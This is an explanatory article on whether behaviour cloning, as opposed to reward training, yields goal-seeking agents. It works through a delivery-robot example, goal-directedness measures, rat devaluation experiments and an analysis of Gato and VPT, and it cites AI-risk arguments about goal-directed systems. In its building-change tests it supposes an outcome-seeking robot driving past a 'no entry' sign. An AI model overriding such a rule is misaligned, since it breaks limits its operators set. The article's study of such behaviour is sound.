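# Imitation-trained and reward-trained agents: does cloning behaviour produce goal pursuit?

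## Training by imitation and training by reward

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training an artificial agent, a program that observes a situation, acts, and then faces the situation that results. An imitation learner learns from recordings of somebody else doing the task. A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error, receiving a number, the reward, after each step. Both ideas are old, and the simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, goes back to the late 1980s and ALVINN, a system that mapped camera images directly to a vehicle's controls. Some of the general-purpose agents of the 2020s also learned mainly by imitation, on a far bigger scale, while others started with imitation and were then trained with rewards.

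An agent trained to imitate a good courier will usually reach the right door. It could be choosing actions because they lead to that door, or because couriers take those actions in similar hallways. Successful deliveries look the same in both cases, but the difference shows when the usual entrance is locked. This difference matters to a larger argument about whether machine learning tends to produce systems that pursue goals.

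### A robot and a charging dock

Suppose a delivery robot is low on battery and is standing in a corridor, one square before a junction. A left turn leads to a charging dock, and a right turn leads to a storeroom, where the robot gets stuck and runs out of battery.

A *state* is a description of the situation complete enough that knowing the past wouldn't help predict what comes next. Here it is the square the robot stands on. An *action* is a move the robot can make: forward, left or right. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is a neural network. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, so $\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{junction}) = 0.8$ means that the robot turns left at the junction 80% of the time. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in it, such as corridor, forward,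 junction, left, dock.

The robot's designers also choose a reward, here 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, so a trip to the dock has a return of 1 and a trip to the storeroom has a return of 0. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes $t$ steps after the first by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two-step trip to the dock has a discounted return of 0.9, and a trip ten steps longer has one of about 0.31. Discounting is one way to build in a preference for speed. The calculations below leave it out.

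The *demonstrator* is the human or program whose recorded behaviour the learner trains on. In this case a human operator drove the robot by remote control for ten trips, turning left on eight and, by mistake, right on two. Most of the literature says "expert", which can overstate the demonstrator's skill. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal or at least good. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a theoretical study of imitation, allows the expert to be any policy, good or bad, and its recordings contain states and actions but no rewards.

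### Two objectives

Behaviour cloning turns the recordings into a prediction exercise. For $n$ recorded trips, the training procedure looks for the policy that minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i),$$

where $s_t^i$ is the state at step $t$ of trip $i$ and $a_t^i$ is what the demonstrator did there. In words: for every recorded step, look up the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action, take its logarithm, flip the sign, and add everything up. The network that comes out is a *clone*.

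This sum does not depend on whether the robot arrived. The loss would be the same if the designers cut the last frame from every recording, so that nobody could tell where the trips ended, or if they moved the reward to the storeroom.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big],$$

which is the average total reward over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy itself produces. How anyone else would have driven does not enter into it. A robot that spins three times on the spot and reverses into the dock has the same return as one that glides in, unless the designers have written smoothness or speed into the reward.

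The two methods update the network's weights in similar ways. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, moves them in the direction $\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)$, where $\nabla$ gives the change in weights that raises the quantity after it fastest and $R(\tau)$ is the return of the trip. Cloning moves them in the direction $\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. Both therefore raise the probability of recorded actions. REINFORCE uses the robot's own trips and weights their actions by the return, so it reinforces every action on a trip that reached the dock and changes nothing after a trip to the storeroom. (Practical versions subtract an average return first, so that failed trips make their actions less likely.) Cloning uses the operator's trips and gives each of the two wrong turns the same weight as each of the eight right ones.

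Some methods combine imitation with reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe cloning only the trips with the highest returns, or weighting each action in the training objective by an estimate of how much better than average it was. Both methods use information about outcomes to train the policy without moving the robot.

Even when designers care about reward, they may have good reason to train an agent by imitation. The corridor gives them no such reason, but in a warehouse or a long video game, an agent that starts by acting at random may almost never reach the reward. If the reward comes only after a thousand steps, it is hard to tell which of them led to it. It is also difficult to write a reward that captures what people want, while demonstrating the behaviour is often easy.

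### Log loss and KL divergence

The quantity $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the *log loss*. The less probable the demonstrator's action is under the policy, the larger the loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the policy gives that action a probability of 1, 0.22 at 0.8, 0.69 at 0.5, 1.61 at 0.2, and 4.61 at 0.01. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a policy that gives zero probability to even one of the demonstrator's actions has an infinite loss.

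The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two whole sets of probabilities. If the demonstrator acts with probabilities $p$ and the policy assigns $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss from using $q$ to predict actions that follow $p$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the formula splits into the average log loss of $q$ minus the average log loss of $p$ itself. The second term depends only on the demonstrator, so lowering the log loss of $q$ lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) derives this equivalence in general, and *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026)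 states it for cloning.

We can compare three policies at the junction, where the operator turns left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. We assume that all three always drive forward to the junction, so the calculation involves only one decision.

| Policy at the junction | Probability of left | Average log loss | KL divergence from the operator | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
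| Matches the operator | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Almost always turns left | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, the operator turns left eight times in ten, for a penalty of 0.01, and right two times in ten, for a penalty of 4.61. The average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61 = 0.93, and subtracting the operator's own average of 0.50 leaves 0.43. So the policy that reaches the dock most reliably is the worst clone of the three, and even a coin toss is a better one. With enough recordings, cloning settles on a 0.8 probability of turning left, which reproduces the operator's mistakes, while reward training pushes that probability towards 1.

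An exact clone nevertheless docks as often as the operator it copies, and it earns the same average return under any reward function. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so a clone that matches the operator's action probabilities produces each trajectory with the same probability. For the same reason, minimising the log loss amounts to finding the policy under which the recorded trips, taken whole, were most likely, and Foster and colleagues build their analysis on this interpretation. Copying a competent demonstrator is enough to explain a clone's high score, so showing that the clone's choices depend on the result requires other evidence.

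An "exact" clone is only guaranteed to match the operator in the states in the recordings, because the cloning loss averages over those states. The operator never drove the robot behind the storeroom shelves, so what a clone does there depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Six recipes

Practitioners combine these ingredients in several ways.

| Recipe | Data used | Does the learner act during training? | Signal that reaches it |
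|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded states and the demonstrator's actions | No | The action the demonstrator took |
| Return conditioning | Recorded trajectories, good and bad, each with its return | No | The action taken, given the return that followed |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Usually, though some versions use recordings alone | A reward function inferred from the demonstrations |
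| Policy distillation | States paired with the outputs of another trained policy | Not necessarily | The other policy's probabilities for every action |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | The learner's own attempts | Yes | Reward |
| Reinforcement learning on top of a clone | Demonstrations, then the learner's own attempts | Only in the second stage | Demonstrated actions, then reward |

Return conditioning can be applied to the junction example by labelling the operator's eight trips to the dock 1 and the other two trips 0. The network then learns to predict the action from the state and the label together. The operator turned left on every trip labelled 1, so the network learns to give left a probability close to 1 whenever the label is 1. With the label set to 1 at run time, the robot docks nearly every time, compared with eight times out of ten for the operator, even though the network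 was trained only to predict actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the operator's driving, then trains a policy on it. The inferred reward is not unique because, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The methods differ mainly in the extra criterion they add to choose among candidate rewards.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) illustrates how distillation differs from imitation learning with a vehicle at a crossroads. An imitation learner receives the choice "turn right". A distilled network receives the probability the teacher gives each turn, such as 80% for one and 20% for the other, so one visit gives it what an imitation learner has to estimate from many. The line between the two is not sharp, though. When the demonstrator is a program and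 only its actions are recorded, the result is ordinary cloning data, even if the program became good through years of reward training.

Reinforcement learning often starts from a clone because the learner can then skip the early stage of acting at random. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) uses this approach in a modern console game. A network first learns to predict the next gamepad action in recordings of human play, and people's preferences between its behaviours then guide further training.

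### Text as a demonstration

That game-playing recipe takes its order of steps from language models, whose first stage of training, pretraining, is a form of imitation. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The writer is the demonstrator, and the document is the trajectory. Pretraining raises the probability that the network gives to the token the writer put next, so its loss is the same as the cloning loss. Foster and colleagues describe log-loss cloning as the basis of this kind of language modelling, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls behaviour cloning the equivalent of next-token prediction for sequential decisions. When the training text includes the record of a chess game, the loss depends on the moves the players made, and the result, if it is printed at the end, is only more text to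 predict.

The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) describes next-word prediction as "arguably" imitative learning, but suggests it may not be true imitation as the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his co-authors defined it, because the model lacks the social setting in which a child learns from other people. This does not change the mathematics, but it is a fair warning against taking "imitation" to mean that the model understands what the writer intended.

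### Generalist agents as evidence

Arguments about where AI is heading often blur the distinction between these objectives. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that highly capable systems will likely learn to plan towards goals represented inside the network. They consider a network that is pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They expect a similar analysis to hold for several related methods, including goal-conditioned prediction and reward training on an inferred reward, but they do not list cloning by itself.

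*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the generalist agents that leading companies are building as systems that will plan and pursue goals across almost all human tasks. It cites two papers for this, one of them on Gato, DeepMind's network for games, chat and robot control. The sentence is about the companies' direction and makes no claim about how Gato works internally, and elsewhere the paper treats imitation of humans as a source of risk separate from reward. Still, Gato is a poor example for the view that training produces goal-seekers, because it learned by predicting recorded tokens, including actions, and never received a signal about its own successes or failures. The same is true of the first version of VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft player, before its developers added reward training.

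If such agents do count as evidence, copying alone must be able to produce outcome-seeking, even though the cloning loss contains no term for outcomes. This may happen because the easiest way for a network to predict the operator's actions is to represent where the operator is trying to go. But the network might instead store only "left at the junction". Both give the same predictions and the same loss on the ten recorded trips, so we cannot tell from the loss which one a clone has learned.

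## What counts as pursuing a goal

We can't tell from the ten recorded trips whether a clone has stored "left at the junction" or "get to the dock", but we can find out by changing the building. Suppose the operator is now more careful and turns left on all ten trips. The building also has a longer route to the dock, straight ahead at the junction, which the operator never uses. A good clone will turn left every time, and it could be doing any of three things.

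*Behaviour reproduction* means copying the actions found in the training data for similar situations, whatever the result. A *simulated goal* is a goal that the network represents in order to predict someone who has it, and the network acts on it only as that person would. *Outcome-seeking* means choosing actions because they lead to a particular result, and changing them when they no longer do.

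A policy with a simulated goal represents the dock as the place the operator is heading for, and this representation helps it pick a turn. But it computes the operator's next move, so anything that would have stopped the operator also stops the policy. An outcome-seeking policy uses the operator's habits at most as a hint about how to reach the dock.

### Changing the building

The table gives the expected behaviour after four changes, each of which the robot can see on its map or through its camera. If the robot could not see a change, all three policies would turn left, which would show only that it did not know about the change.

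| Change | Behaviour reproduction | Simulated goal | Outcome-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pallet blocks the left corridor | Turns left and stops against the pallet | Takes the long way round, if the operator would have | Takes the long way round |
| Staff move the dock to the storeroom on the right | Turns left and reaches a bare wall | Turns right, as the operator would have | Turns right |
| The dock no longer gives power | Turns left and docks | Docks only if the operator, knowing this, would have | Stays away if it seeks power, docks if it seeks the dock |
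| A pallet blocks the left corridor and a "no entry" sign hangs across the long way round | Turns left and stops against the pallet | Stops and waits, as the operator would have | Drives past the sign |

In the recordings, standing on the dock and gaining charge always happened together. The dead dock separates them. A robot that keeps returning to a dead dock may be copying the recorded behaviour, or it may be seeking the dock itself. We would need the pallet test or the moved-dock test to tell which.

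Only the sign separates a simulated goal from outcome-seeking, and it does so only because we know the operator obeys signs. If the operator were someone who ducks under the tape, both policies would drive through. An outcome-seeking policy might also stop, if the result it seeks includes not breaking the rules. In another version of the test, the robot's map shows a service lift that the operator never knew about. An outcome-seeking policy would take the robot to the lift, while a policy acting on a simulated goal would leave it alone. The better that policy was at predicting the operator, the more reliably it would ignore the lift.

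All of these changes have to be new to the policy. If the recordings had included fifty blocked corridors and fifty detours, the policy would just be reproducing recorded behaviour by taking the detour.

### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology have worked on similar tests to explain why a salmon swimming home seems to have a goal and a falling stone doesn't. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews Ernest Nagel's 1977 account, which rests on two properties. *Plasticity* means a system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points. *Persistence* means it keeps heading for the goal when something pushes it off course, because its parts adjust to compensate.

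Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate persistence and plasticity with a homing torpedo. It shows persistence when the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it then turns back towards the ship. It shows plasticity by finding the ship whether launched from the south or the west. The pallet in the corridor mainly tests persistence. To test plasticity, we could start the robot on the far side of the building, where turning left at the first junction would not help it reach its destination.

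Lee and McShea measure both persistence and plasticity. Their persistence score is how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Their plasticity score compares the length of its path with a straight line to the goal, from various starting distances. They applied the scores to bacteria swimming towards food and to a person following heat, and concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees. But they deliberately set no threshold, and the scores require a known goal, so these measures can't settle whether a cloned agent has a goal.

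The standard counterexample to these behavioural criteria is a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom from any side and after any nudge. Nagel added a condition to exclude it, but Okasha judges that no version of this approach has succeeded. Some versions also fail when the goal doesn't exist, as when a salmon's home stream has dried up. People are a problem too, because they often abandon their goals. Andrew Woodfield instead argued in 1976 that the core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that the wider idea covers processes that come from an inner state suitably like wanting. Okasha also thinks an inner representation of the goal is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common.

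Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, count "coherent abandonment" among the proper ways for a goal-directed action to end. So stopping at the sign is not evidence that the operator or the robot's policy lacked a goal. It shows only that the goal was not to reach the dock under all circumstances.

Passing the tests can also mislead. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it, and seem to plan the route in advance. Experiments showed that they use a rule of thumb based on horizontal lines in their field of view. A clone might likewise get round the pallet with a rule such as "if the way is shut, take the next opening", which would just as easily take it past the dock. One detour is therefore weak evidence of goal pursuit, and it is much better to test the agent on a range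 of unfamiliar obstacles.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

The dead dock resembles an experiment that psychologists use to tell goal-directed action from habit. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for, and others averse to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) recounts that they did this by following sucrose pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than those averse to the free food.

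Both groups had been ill and had acquired an aversion, so feeling unwell can't explain the difference in how much they pressed. The lever gave nothing during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing it brought a food they disliked. They must have learned separately that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are bad, and then combined the two. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press when a lever was present, the groups would have pressed equally.

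Reward training doesn't guarantee outcome-seeking either, which matters for the comparison with imitation. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a series of studies found that moderately trained animals respond when the reward is devalued, while overtrained ones carry on regardless. But *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that in rats that earned food according to how many times they pressed a lever, goal-directed control seemed to grow with further training. The amount of training alone therefore doesn't determine whether an animal is pursuing a goal, and we have to run the devaluation test to find out.

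The test can also fail to detect a goal. In several experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats that had been ill once after eating sucrose kept pressing the lever for it until they tasted it again. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues then trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats did less of the second action, which was closer to the reward, but they did less of the first only after tasting the sucrose again. A robot that drives once to a dead dock after its log has recorded the fault may likewise be pursuing a goal, even though it doesn't act on the fault until it reaches the dock.

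A recent experiment with a language model comes close to a devaluation test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could move through small grids to a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first, and it always did. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

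Most of these moves fit outcome-seeking, but the agent's tendency to go toward the key looks more like reproduction, perhaps because keys in games usually matter. Arghal and colleagues warn that such failures can also reflect limited ability, so they examined the network's internals as well. That approach bears on whether predicting a goal-directed demonstrator requires representing the goal.

### Agents and devices

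If we can describe any policy either as following a rule or as pursuing a goal, we can ask which description predicts its behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this question into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating something as having beliefs and desires is a strategy for predicting it. A *device*, in their terms, is a mapping from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a system described by the goal it optimises. With equal prior odds, the probability that an observed history $h$ came from an agent is

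$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h) + M_d(h)},$$

where $M_d(h)$ is the average probability that the candidate devices give to the observed actions, and $M_g(h)$ is the same average over candidate agents. The agents make mistakes: each one takes a best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$.

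We can apply this to a simplified junction where the device chooses once per trip whether to go left, go right or wait. The dock is on the left in the recorded building, on the right in a second version, and on the right behind a "no entry" sign in a third. In the third case, the operator would have waited for help. The only candidate goal is reaching the dock. We assume that a device has a separate rule for each version of the building and that all action probabilities are equally likely beforehand.

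A device then gives ten identical choices in one version a probability of $2!\,10!/12! = 1/66$. For the agent, suppose $T^+$ of $T$ choices were the best ones for its goal, and $T^-$ were not. The probability is

$$M_g = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{T^-} \frac{1}{T+1} \binom{T}{T^+}^{-1},$$

where the half appears because a mistaken agent has two wrong options to choose from. Ten left turns in the recorded building give $1/11$, so the probability of an agent is $\frac{1/11}{1/11 + 1/66} = 0.86$. All three policies get this score, including the one that merely reproduces behaviour, because so far they have done exactly the same thing. The agent description comes out ahead only because "it goes to the dock" commits itself to one action in advance, while the device rule could have been anything.

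Over ten more trips with the dock on the right, the behaviour-reproduction policy keeps turning left, and its probability of being an agent falls to about one in a million. The other two policies turn right, and the probability for each rises to 0.995.

Orseau and colleagues ran a fuller version on paths through a grid, with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their method classified a system running in circles as a device, and also one that turned whenever it met a wall, though we might be tempted to say that it "wants to avoid walls". It classified a path straight to the magenta balloon as an agent's, with odds of about 940 to 1. A clumsy route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, also counted as an agent's. So did a path that headed for one balloon and then switched to another, provided the model allowed for occasional changes of goal.

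Under their definition, whether a system is an agent depends on the most useful description of it, however it works internally. One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network is purely reactive and can choose strong moves without look-ahead search, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. A system trained by imitation could qualify as an agent in the same way.

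### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they produce a quantity instead of a choice between two hypotheses. Take a utility function $U$, a number attached to each outcome. Build a family of model policies that pursue $U$ with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision these are

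$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the model acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action ever more reliably. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better the best of these models predicts the observed policy than random guessing does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{A}\right],$$

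where $A$ is the number of available actions. Over several decisions the terms add up, and $U(s,a)$ gives way to a value that takes later decisions into account.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A policy that can't affect the utility scores zero.

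The maximum at the three-option junction is $\log 3 = 1.10$. The table compares both measures, with reaching the dock as the goal. Each row adds ten trips to those in the row above, and MEG is the average per trip.

| Trips so far | Policy | Probability of an agent | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded building | All three | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Plus moved dock | Behaviour reproduction | About 1 in a million | 0.06 |
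| Plus moved dock | Simulated goal, outcome-seeking | 0.995 | 1.10 |
| Plus moved dock behind a sign | Behaviour reproduction | Under 1 in a billion | 0 |
| Plus moved dock behind a sign | Simulated goal | About 3 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| Plus moved dock behind a sign | Outcome-seeking | 0.9999 | 1.10 |

The policy acting on a simulated goal now looks like a device only because the list of goals was too short. If we add "reach the dock, but wait if a sign forbids it", its probability of being an agent returns to 0.9998, and its MEG for that goal is 1.10. Neither measure accounts for pursuing a goal on somebody else's behalf, so both treat a faithful model of a rule-abiding operator as an agent with rule-abiding goals. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the operator the policy is predicting without changing the building.

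MEG also depends heavily on which situations a policy meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it describes behaviour only in those situations, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different ones. They suggest that interventions may help separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour. MEG depends just as much on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

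### Does all behaviour maximise something?

For any behaviour, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A robot pushing against a pallet and a stone would then both count as perfect maximisers. If having a goal means only that some utility function fits the behaviour, then everything has a goal, and cloning trivially produces goal pursuit.

The usual reply is that the goal must be simple and must predict behaviour in situations other than those used to choose it. A utility function that lists the ten recorded trips move by move fails both tests, because it is as long as the record and predicts nothing about pallets. Orseau and colleagues formalise simplicity by giving a description of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

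They also note that a general programming language can describe an agent as a device, by including a short program that works out the best actions for a goal. The device description is then longer than the agent description only by the fixed length of that program, so the odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed a fixed limit, however much behaviour is observed. They address this with a prior that also penalises computing time.

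Requiring the utility function to be simple and predictive still doesn't rule out "maximise left turns", which is as short as "reach the dock" and correctly predicts what behaviour reproduction does with the pallet, the moved dock, the dead dock and the sign. The utility function must also be about results. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by measuring goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as where the robot ends up.

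The goal "be in the left corridor" passes this filter, but we can test whether a robot has it. If a pallet blocked the entrance, a robot with that goal would drive round and come in from the other end, whereas one that only reproduced behaviour would stay standing against the pallet.

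## What Gato and VPT learned from demonstrations

DeepMind's Gato and OpenAI's VPT, both released in 2022, were built to find out how much skill an agent could learn from recordings. Their developers mostly reported scores and counts of items collected, and didn't test how the agents responded when a goal was moved or the route to it was blocked. Some of the results still help distinguish reproducing behaviour from pursuing a goal. Others look like evidence of goals, but that evidence is weaker once we consider where the data came from.

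### Gato's training data

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network of 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks, that plays Atari games, captions pictures, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it works only on tokens, so Reed and colleagues converted all the data into tokens. Words become entries in a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, and button presses become whole numbers. Each joint angle becomes one of 1,024 bins, and each image becomes a row of small square patches. Each step of a recording becomes its observation tokens, a separator and its action tokens. A trip down our corridor would become camera patches, separator, "forward", camera patches, separator, "left".

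The loss for a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}),$$

where $m_l$ is 1 if token $l$ is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. This is the cloning loss, with all the earlier tokens in place of the state. Because of the mask $m_l$, the network pays no penalty for a wrong guess about the next camera image or the next joint angle. A policy that chooses actions for their results needs some way of telling what those results will be, and Gato's training never directly rewarded that. It may have learned something about results anyway, wherever that made the recorded actions easier to predict.

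Recordings of control tasks made up about 85% of Gato's training sequences, and text and captioned images made up the rest. For most environments, DeepMind trained a separate agent with reinforcement learning and recorded its play while it was still improving. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the demonstrator was instead a scripted bot with access to extra information, and in one set of robot tasks it was an agent that had learned from human demonstrations.

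Reed and colleagues then kept only the episodes whose return was at least 80% of the "expert return", the demonstrator's best average return over a long run of episodes. The same filter would remove the operator's two trips to the storeroom, so an exact clone of the remaining episodes would dock every time. Gato's good scores are therefore partly due to the information about outcomes used to choose its training data.

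### Prompts as task labels

Many of Gato's 604 tasks look alike at the start. A picture of three coloured blocks on a table, for example, doesn't show which one should go on top. Gato has no task label, so Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode by the same demonstrator on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which they call a form of goal conditioning, because the end of a successful episode often shows the finished job. In testing, they prompted Gato with a successful demonstration.

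The prompt may do much less than give the network a goal. At test time it was, by default, the first 1,024 tokens of the demonstration. One image can take more than a hundred tokens, so in some environments the prompt covered only the first few steps. Reed and colleagues also report that different kinds of prompt gave very similar results, and that in new environments a prompt brought no significant improvement over no prompt. They attribute this to the short context. These findings are consistent with the network using the prompt to identify which set of recordings to continue, which is behaviour reproduction. To test for more than that, we could prompt the network with a picture of an arrangement that no demonstrator built and see whether it builds it.

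### Gato's scores

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator's, averaging 50 runs per task. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, but its average scores were uneven across domains.

| Domain | Demonstrator | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | Scripted bot with extra information | 93.2 |
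| DeepMind Lab (moving through 3D mazes) | Reward-trained agent | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | Reward-trained agent | 87.0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | Reward-trained agent | 68.0 |
| Atari (51 games) | Reward-trained agents | 30.9 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, from images | Reward-trained agents | 26.3 |

The headline score depends heavily on DeepMind Lab, which supplies 254 of the tasks. Only 18 of the recorded Lab levels generate a new map for every episode. The others keep nearly the same map and mostly change the wall colours and lighting. A network could do well on those levels by copying the recorded routes, so copying is enough to explain the score. The levels with new maps require more than copying, but the average doesn't separate them out. A better test would use a level with a fixed map, block the corridor that most of the recorded episodes use, and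 leave a longer route open.

Sokoban looks like a stronger case for goals because some pushes can't be undone, and Reed and colleagues write that a player has to plan ahead to succeed. But the demonstrator may have done all the planning. Gato trained on about 27,000 recorded Sokoban episodes, and a network can learn which push tends to come next in similar positions without working out where the push leads. Gato's score of 68 is consistent with all three readings. We could look for plasticity by starting Gato in positions that a good player would never get into but could still solve. The recordings contain few such positions because the filter kept only good episodes.

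In BabyAI the instruction changes from episode to episode, and Gato scores above 80% on nearly every level and 75% on the hardest. An agent that had only memorised a fixed route would be very unlikely to score that well, but one that had learned which move the demonstration bot usually made, given the instruction and nearby objects, might. We could test this by blocking a doorway with an object that never stood there in the recordings and seeing whether Gato clears it.

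Gato reached the average human score or better on 23 Atari games, but the agents that supplied its training recordings scored much higher. Most of this gap seems to come from fitting so many tasks into one network, which Reed and colleagues kept small enough to control a robot in real time, rather than from copying itself. When they trained a network of the same size in the same supervised way on the 51 Atari games alone, it beat the average human on 44 of them. On the other seven, the demonstrators were also below the human average.

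Neither Atari score shows whether the network plays for points. To test this, we could adapt the devaluation test used on rats. We would make the dots in *Ms. Pac-Man* fatal, let the network see the character die from eating one, and count how many more it eats while the death is still in its context. A network that only reproduces behaviour would keep eating, while one that simulates a human player or one that seeks to survive would stop.

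### Stacking blocks

The robot tasks come closer to testing a change of goal. In all of Gato's original robot data, the arm stacks a red block on a blue one and ignores a green one. With block shapes that weren't in the training data, Gato did about as well as an earlier network trained by cloning on this task alone (success rates were 24.5% against 23% on one set of shapes, for example, and 66.5% against 66% on another).

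To teach Gato to stack the blue block on the green one, Reed and colleagues then recorded 500 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse, which took two hours and 45 minutes. They trained Gato further on these and some simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts, though it usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up.

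Gato's earlier training evidently helped, probably because it had already learned how to see, grip and place blocks. It learned which blocks to choose from the new demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that skills carry over to a new goal, but not whether Gato pursues either goal or copies the movements that go with it.

Knocking the blue block off the tower would be a poor test of Gato's persistence. To keep up with the real arm, Reed and colleagues had to cut Gato's context to a length of one, so it reacted to the current view with no record of what it had just done. After the knock, the table would look much like the start of a recorded episode, and that alone would probably make the arm reach for the block again. Putting a loose lid over the green block would be a more informative test. A policy that copies movements would set the blue block on the lid, while one with the goal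 of putting blue on green would take the lid off first. A policy with a simulated goal would also take it off if the demonstrators would have done so.

Reed and colleagues also held back four tasks from training. Demonstrations were too long to fit in the context, so they trained a smaller version of Gato further, again by cloning, on up to 1,000 episodes of each new task. Earlier training on all the data helped most on two tasks that don't involve images, balancing a pole on a cart and assembling parts with a simulated arm. It didn't help on the Atari game *Boxing*, where a network that started from random weights seemed to do better. So what Gato carries over depends on how much a new task resembles the old ones, which is what we would expect from copying. But an agent with a general drive to win games could also fail at *Boxing* if it couldn't make sense of the new screen.

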